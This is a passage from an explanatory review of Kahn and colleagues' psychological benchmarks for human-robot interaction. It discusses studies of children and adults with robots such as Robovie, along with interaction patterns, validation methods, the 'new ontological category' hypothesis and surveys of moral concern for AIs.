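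Shen describes a study that did include a human partner, in which 256 children aged 8 to 12 played a card-guessing game alone, with a friend or with a talking robot called iCat. They smiled, laughed and gestured more with the robot than alone, but less than with the friend. The study does not show whether they would have compromised with iCat as Sam does with Jessie.

### Conventionality

Kahn and colleagues did not state a question for the conventionality benchmark, but they implied one about whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as Turiel did, when the other party is a robot. People who see insulting a robot as merely bad manners are treating it differently from a person.

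The example in the 2007 paper was Freier's research, then in progress, with an animated character on a computer screen. In the finished study, Freier (2008) had 60 children aged 8 and 9 interact with the character and then watch a researcher do the same. During a game of tic-tac-toe, the researcher broke a convention by drawing triangles instead of Xs and Os. The researcher also called the character stupid for making a poor move. Freier then interviewed the children about both acts and about similar acts between humans.

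The children distinguished the insult from the triangles. They were significantly more likely to see a moral violation when the character could say that it was hurt and claim its own rights. Freier could measure this effect because he had two conditions, whereas every child in the closet study heard Robovie protest.

Shen reports that 90% of the children judged the insult a moral violation, but this is not comparable with the 31% who met all three conditions for moral reasoning about Robovie. Freier looked at whether children thought the act was wrong regardless of rules and customs, but did not also require them to give a reason based on the character's welfare or fair treatment. A child who thinks name-calling is wrong everywhere because it makes people mean could count towards the 90% without caring about the character. The children in the closet study were also older on average.

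The children's responses to Robovie's mistake about the color of their shoes offer some evidence about manners. Although every child later remembered the mistake, 58% had not corrected it. When the interviewer asked these children why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward. One said he or she had only just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him". Another 8% thought correcting Robovie would have been pointless, which is closer to how people usually think about a machine's errors.

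Those children followed a convention with a robot, whereas the children in Freier's study judged someone else's breach of a convention. Neither study covers conventions that people might invent specifically for robots, such as saying goodbye before switching one off.

### Creativity

Kahn and colleagues asked whether people will interact with robots "as partners in a joint creative enterprise", not whether a robot can be creative or can help people create things with each other.

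Kahn and his colleagues distinguished partnership from one-sided creativity, in which a person acts on an object, as a sculptor does with stone. A child who finds a clever way to build a robot from a kit is creative in this one-sided sense, with the robot as the material. To illustrate partnership, they imagined two children playing at castles. One suggests the theme, and the other decides to be a prince and uses a broom as his horse. The first then turns a chair into the castle, climbs on it and announces a sword fight. Each idea depends on the one before, and neither child could have planned the whole story.

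*Human creativity can be facilitated through interacting with a social robot* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 young adults produced their most creative ideas in a small Zen rock garden. In one condition, Robovie, again controlled by a hidden operator, encouraged people with questions such as "Can you think of another way to do that?" and showed them relevant pictures and a video clip from the web. In the other condition, people worked through a slide presentation of the same core information at their own pace. Those with Robovie kept going for longer and produced almost twice as many creative expressions.

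The extra time explains some of the difference. According to the team's project report for the US National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces, the effect was weaker once the researchers accounted for how long people had worked. Robovie may therefore have helped partly by keeping people at the task.

The experiment tests only part of the benchmark because no participant worked with a human partner. People may have done better with Robovie than with slides because it felt like a collaborator, but they may also have responded to its encouragement or to feeling that somebody was waiting for another idea. Putting a human in Robovie's place would have shown whether people treat the robot's suggestions as they would a person's. Robovie also acted more like a coach than like either child in the castle game, since it mostly prompted people to come up with their own ideas.

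An earlier study in the same project is more directly relevant to partnership. According to the project report, all the participants worked creatively with a robot, and most of them, especially those with the highest creativity scores, built its ideas into their own. But borrowing an idea doesn't require a partner, since people also take ideas from books.

### Authenticity of relation

The last benchmark concerns whether a person can have what the philosopher Martin Buber called an I-You relationship with a robot. Kahn and colleagues started from the ordinary assumption that people use computers, for example to send email or find their way. Freier had questioned whether people "use" humanlike robots in the same sense, because saying that someone uses another person is usually an accusation. It suggests coercion, as in slavery, or false friendship, as when a girl is nice to someone only to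 meet that person's brother.

Kahn and colleagues wanted a theory of human-robot interaction that included use as one part of a wider social and moral relationship. People get things from each other, but they also keep promises, take offence and respect each other's privacy. Autonomy, accountability, privacy, reciprocity and conventionality were already categories for such a theory.

Kahn and his colleagues then used Buber's distinction between I-It and I-You relationships to move from interaction to authentic relation. In an I-It relationship, a person treats another as something to classify, act upon and use. In an I-You relationship, the person meets the other freely, in the present and with their whole being, without concepts coming between them. A doctor who sees the next patient only as a case of pneumonia has an I-It relationship with her, however polite their conversation is.

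Buber thought that whatever increases people's ability to use the world generally reduces their power to relate to it. This suggests that a robot, as a piece of technology, can only be an It. Kahn and colleagues thought this might not hold if people experienced robots as like people.

Buber also allowed for partial forms of the I-You relationship. He placed relationships with animals, which can respond to a person, at the "threshold of mutuality". A plant cannot reply, but he thought that a person who attends to a tree with an open mind still meets something in it. He called this sphere, which reaches "from the stones to the stars", the pre-threshold. Kahn and colleagues asked whether a robot might become a You as an animal does, as a plant does, or in some way of its own.

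Kahn and colleagues admitted that an I-You relationship is hard to assess even between two people. Buber's account makes it especially hard, because he held that a person cannot describe the You while meeting it, and an interviewer has to ask for a description. Of the nine benchmarks, this one least fits the requirement that researchers be able to turn each into a testable claim. They kept it because they thought it pointed to an essential and beautiful part of human life.

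### Keeping a robot's secret

*Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015) describes an experiment on a more measurable form of closeness. 81 adults each took a 20-minute laboratory tour led by a highly sociable Robovie, a human who behaved the same way, or a Robovie with only rudimentary social behaviour. The sociable robot confided a "personal" failing, and each guide asked the visitor to keep a secret. Later, with the robot still present, the experimenter asked directly about the secret.

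Of the people who met the sociable robot, 59% kept its secret, compared with 67% for the human and 11% for the rudimentary robot. The difference between the sociable robot and the human was not statistically significant. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only 27 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Keeping a secret isn't enough to show an authentic relationship, since lawyers keep the secrets of clients they dislike and hotel receptionists keep those of guests they barely notice. The visitors may also have found it awkward to betray the robot in its presence, much as many children were too polite to correct Robovie about their shoes. The robot's presence alone cannot explain the result, since few people kept the rudimentary robot's secret. But sociable behaviour could have made betrayal more embarrassing without deepening the relationship.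 Asking people a week later, with no robot in the room, would help distinguish loyalty from embarrassment.

The children in the closet study expressed a similar mix of closeness and distance. Although 77% said Robovie could be their friend and 57% said they could trust it with a secret, very few objected to a person owning or selling it. In Buber's terms, they seemed ready to treat Robovie as a You when talking with it, but also as an It that could be owned and sold.

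### Whether such closeness is desirable

Kahn and his colleagues did not assume that a robot's success on these benchmarks would be good for people. In the secret-keeping paper, they ask whether psychological intimacy with robots is "even desirable", and if so in what contexts. In their study of AIBO forums, Friedman and colleagues had worried that people, and children in particular, would accept robotic pets without the moral responsibilities of keeping an animal, which can starve if neglected.

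After the preschool study, Kahn and colleagues predicted that children's moral relationships with robotic pets would be "impoverished". Most of the children recognised that AIBO was not alive, and the researchers compared caring for it to crying when a tow truck takes an old car to the junkyard. The feeling is real, but they thought it draws on feelings that people may first have to develop with living beings. They also feared that robots would replace some of children's time with people and animals while offering only part of what a living companion does. They thought humanoids would at first be less satisfying than robotic animals, because people don't expect full conversation from a dog.

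Kahn later extended the warning to robot nannies. In remarks published by the University of Washington, he said that designers should worry about "dumbing down relationships" and stunting children's emotional and intellectual growth. He expected companies to choose the most profitable design, which might not be the best one for children. The two designs could differ in a case like Jessie's. A robot that tells a child to go home may teach him to compromise, but his parents may prefer to buy one that always plays the game he wants.

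Some of the studies that Shen reviews found benefits. Japanese schoolchildren improved their English over two weeks with Robovie, and a Nao robot helped children manage pain and anxiety during medical procedures. These gains on particular tasks don't show whether a robot companion would make a child better or worse at friendship. To find out, researchers would have to follow children who live with robots for years and observe how they get on with other children.

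## How other researchers have used and questioned the benchmarks

Kahn and his colleagues published the nine benchmarks alongside competing proposals in *Psychological Benchmarks of Human–Robot Interaction*, an eight-article special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies* edited by Kahn and MacDorman (2007). The other authors used "benchmark" to mean quite different things. Billy Lee proposed nonverbal intimacy, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass asked whether robots can be teammates, and Sylvain Calinon and Aude Billard wrote about robots that learn a task from a human teacher's demonstration.

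Justine Cassell and Andrea Tartaro, who worked on embodied conversational agents (animated characters that talk and gesture on a screen), proposed a single benchmark called intersubjectivity. They asked whether people respond to a character's behaviour as they do to each other's, including in ways they don't notice, and they thought roboticists should ask the same about robots. Many designers of such characters had concentrated instead on making them look lifelike.

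Kahn's benchmarks also concern people's responses, but only in areas that he and his colleagues considered fundamental to human life, and they depend heavily on what people judge to be right. The two approaches can therefore give different results for the same robot. For example, people who look away from the android Repliee while they think, as they would with a human, are responding to it as Cassell and Tartaro wanted, but they may still see nothing wrong with selling it.

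David Feil-Seifer, Kristine Skinner and Maja Matarić applied the idea of benchmarks to socially assistive robots, which help people through social contact, such as by encouraging a patient to keep exercising. They took measures of success from medicine and anthropology as well as psychology and HRI, and included a robot's effects on the wider population. For these robots, being humanlike is at most a means of helping people, so a robot that patients adore has still failed if they stop doing their exercises.

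### From benchmarks to interaction patterns

Kahn's own group soon took up the more practical question of what a robot should do to be sociable. The architect Christopher Alexander had described design patterns, solutions to common building problems that a builder can carry out in many ways. In *Design patterns for sociality in human-robot interaction*, Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2008) adapted the idea to robots and described eight patterns. They hoped that reusing the patterns would save researchers time.

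An introduction is one example. People may shake hands or bow, and no two introductions are exactly alike, but anyone can recognise one. The group later called these units interaction patterns and defined them much as it had defined the benchmarks, as essential features of social interaction that are too abstract to equate with any one example.

Kahn and colleagues scripted the closet study by putting nine of the patterns in order, and they recorded how the children responded to each. They separated minimal replies from extended ones that carried the conversation further. For comparison, they used an automated telephone line, where callers read out their card number but rarely tell the machine that they enjoyed talking to it too.

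| Interaction pattern | What Robovie did | Children who gave an extended reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Greeted the child and shook hands | 66 |
| Directing the other's activity | Asked the child to point to a coral | 58 |
| Walking together and sharing interests | Talked about its past and its concern for the ocean | 38 |
| Prosocial request | Asked for help with a ball in its way | 48 |
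| Pregnant pause | Said nothing when first alone with the child | 2 |
| Recovery from mistakes | Praised the child's shoes but got the color wrong | 94 |
| Turn-taking in a game | Played I Spy | 27 |
| Physical intimacy | Asked for a hug | 14 |
| Claiming unfair treatment | Objected to going into the closet | 3 |

Thirty-eight percent of the children said something to Robovie at least once that went beyond what the situation called for, such as "Robovie, you look nice!" Almost every child was chatty in the compliment pattern but few were in the hug pattern, so the choice of pattern would have greatly affected the results of a study that scripted only one.

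An interaction pattern is something the robot does, while a benchmark concerns how people respond. For instance, when Robovie claims it is being treated unfairly, children can show whether they think its treatment matters. Kahn and colleagues chose and ordered the patterns to draw each child into an increasingly complex relationship with Robovie before the closet scene. The results therefore show how children can respond to a carefully built 15-minute script, and are less useful for predicting how they would treat a robot whose designers had no such aim.

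Kahn and colleagues were uneasy about the last pattern. A robot that protests about its treatment claims moral standing, which they thought robots do not have and arguably never can. But a robot that lets a child order it about might teach the child to treat people the same way. They had no easy answer. Their one suggestion was to keep describing the richest forms of human experience, such as love, free will and the awe of sleeping under the night sky, and to use these as benchmarks for holding designers to account. The benchmarks, which in 2007 had mainly been a way to measure a designer's success, were now also a reminder of what a robot might not provide.

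### Whether such broad categories can be validated

Awe under the night sky is hard to measure, and so are some of the original nine benchmarks. One researcher might measure reciprocity by counting how often a child rolls a ball to a robot, and another by asking whether the child would comfort the robot. If their results conflicted, they couldn't use the benchmark to decide which of them had measured reciprocity. A critic could conclude that the categories are too loose to validate.

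Kahn answered this kind of criticism in *Validating characterizations of sociality in HRI*. He was defending interaction patterns, but much of his reply applies to the benchmarks too. He named five approaches to validity: psychometric, literary, modelling, philosophical and structural. He thought people too often ask only for psychometric validity, without being clear about what it involves or knowing what the other approaches offer.

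Psychometric validation checks a measuring instrument, for example by testing whether a questionnaire gives stable results and whether its scores track what it is supposed to measure. It cannot establish that privacy is fundamental to human life. The case for including privacy has to rest on argument, as Turiel's case for generalizability did, so a philosophical approach seems right for choosing the categories. But the finding that 31% of children reasoned morally about Robovie is a measurement, and readers can fairly ask whether it measures moral standing.

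Kahn's group did some of this checking. In the closet study, they combined the 14 moral questions into a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. An alpha close to 1 means that people who side with the robot on one question tend to side with it on the others, but it doesn't show what the questions have in common. One of the 14 was whether a person can sell Robovie, though children who object to hitting a dog seldom object to selling one.

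A cluster analysis, which sorted the children by their patterns of answers, gives better evidence that the categories are distinct. The largest group, 29 of the 90, scored high on all three of the study's scales, which covered Robovie's mental states, social qualities and moral standing. But eight children scored high on moral standing, averaging 10.3 out of 14, and low on mental states, averaging 1.6 out of 4, so they were not simply rating how much they liked Robovie. Eight is a small number, though, and cluster analysis sorts people into groups whether or not the groups are real.

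Other researchers have used psychometric methods from the start. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) developed and evaluated a standard questionnaire about people's experiences with artificial social agents in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, partly so that researchers could replicate each other's findings. In the 2007 paper's terms, the questionnaire is an instrument, not a benchmark. The two are compatible because researchers can validate each instrument they use for a benchmark, even if the benchmark itself rests on argument.

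### Whether "human" is the right end of the scale

A different objection is that robots may not belong anywhere on a line from machine to human. When the interviewer in the closet study asked the children whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit to either answer. This last group talked about Robovie as in between or as fitting neither category. One child called it "half living, half not".

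Kahn and colleagues compared this to showing somebody an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. The person understands the question, but neither answer is right. They suggested, calling the idea highly speculative, that robots may become a kind of thing of their own, "technologically alive". Kahn, Reichert and colleagues (2011) had already named the idea in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction*, and Kahn and Shen (2017) returned to it in *NOC NOC, Who's There?*

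The name "new ontological category" is confusing because the evidence for the category is what people say about robots. In the 2007 paper's terms, that evidence can support only the psychological claim that people put robots in a category of their own, not an ontological claim about what robots are.

According to Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, the hypothesis predicts that today's adults may go on treating robots as exceptions to the division between animate beings and inanimate objects, but that children who grow up with sophisticated robots will form a third category with the same status as "animal" and "artifact". Weisman doubts that this would be as unprecedented as it sounds. Plants, germs and spirits have long been hard to classify as animate or inanimate, and young children are known to struggle with plants. Perhaps the division was never clear-cut, and robots are another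 example of something that doesn't fit it easily.

Weisman also suggests asking people which forces act on a thing instead of which category it belongs to. Humans are subject to gravity, illness, goals and friendships. People tend to think of robots as subject to gravity and goals, and children often add friendships, but hardly anyone past early childhood adds illness. A child who calls Robovie half living may mean that it has feelings but cannot catch a cold, which would not require a third category.

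Some of the 38% of children who declined to call Robovie "living" or "not living" may not have had a settled view. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) points out that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing the state is real, and may have no belief about the robot's mind. The children's responses could likewise express a third category or uncertainty. Researchers could distinguish these by asking the same children again a month later, and by asking whether anything else belongs in the same category as Robovie.

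The evidence on older age groups is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* reports that teenagers, adults and the elderly also see social robots as crossing the usual boundaries. Weisman, however, finds that older children and adults widely agree that robots are non-living machines. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants rated a perfectly humanlike robot at 0.95 for being a living organism, compared with 7.62 for a human. They also rated its service lower, at 5.27 against 6.83.

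The hypothesis fits the wording of the 2007 proposal. Kahn and colleagues defined their weak psychological claim as the view that people would see a robot as a machine, "or at least not as a human", which leaves room for something that is neither. They also wondered whether reciprocity with robots would take a hybrid form. But the hypothesis changes the goal. If robots are a third kind of thing, a score halfway between machine and human doesn't mean that the designer is halfway to the goal.

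This criticism weakens the goal more than the method, provided researchers don't add the nine results together. Most children in the closet study saw Robovie as a possible friend but thought it was acceptable to sell it. Averaging these two answers would make Robovie look moderately humanlike, whereas keeping them separate shows that the children saw it as neither a person nor an ordinary object.

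### Testing the system or the people who meet it

Most current tests of humanlike AI examine the system's own answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues define a humanlike system as one whose judgments resemble people's, including their mistakes and uncertainty. They checked nine existing tests of abilities such as moral reasoning and detecting irony, which score a system against one correct answer per question. When 117 people answered a sample of the questions, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of recognizing whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

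Ying and colleagues recommend comparing systems with the spread of real human answers. Kahn's group made a similar comparison when they asked the children about a person in the closet as well as Robovie. But Ying and colleagues would ask a machine whether an act is permissible and see whether it answers as people do, while Kahn's group asked people whether an act against the machine is permissible. A chatbot could therefore match human moral judgments perfectly even if its users saw nothing wrong with deleting it.

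Even critics of ordinary AI tests often focus on the system. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes adding a psychological profile to the usual benchmark scores, but the profile covers the system's dispositions, such as how easily a user can sway it.

Studies of moral consideration are closer to Kahn's approach. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of pairs of AIs and asked which AI it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied in up to seven features, and each person made 13 choices. The figures below show how much a feature raised the chance that people chose an AI, compared with an AI that lacked the feature entirely.

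| Feature of the AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Uses human language | 11 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and care most about those that seem to mean well. Their results imply that Kahn's benchmarks can affect one another, since people gave more moral standing to an AI that makes its own moral judgments. The results also strengthen the suspicion that Robovie's talk of fear and hurt feelings raised the children's concern for it.

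The study by Ladak and colleagues cannot show how much anyone cares about AIs, because a person who thought harming either AI was fine still had to choose between them. It also relied on written descriptions, whereas the children in Kahn's study had just spent 15 minutes with Robovie. Kahn's method is better for learning how far concern for one robot goes, and Ladak and colleagues' method for learning what produces that concern.

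No study appears to apply all nine benchmarks to the same robot, although later papers cite the list. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) covers two closely related categories together, with questions about the moral agency and moral standing of 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including an adult human and an ant. The closet study dealt with moral standing, reciprocity, politeness and, in one question, autonomy, and it took more than an hour per child. Adding the scavenger hunt, the rock garden and the secret-keeping tour would require several sessions with each person, and repeating them with a human partner in Robovie's place would double that number.
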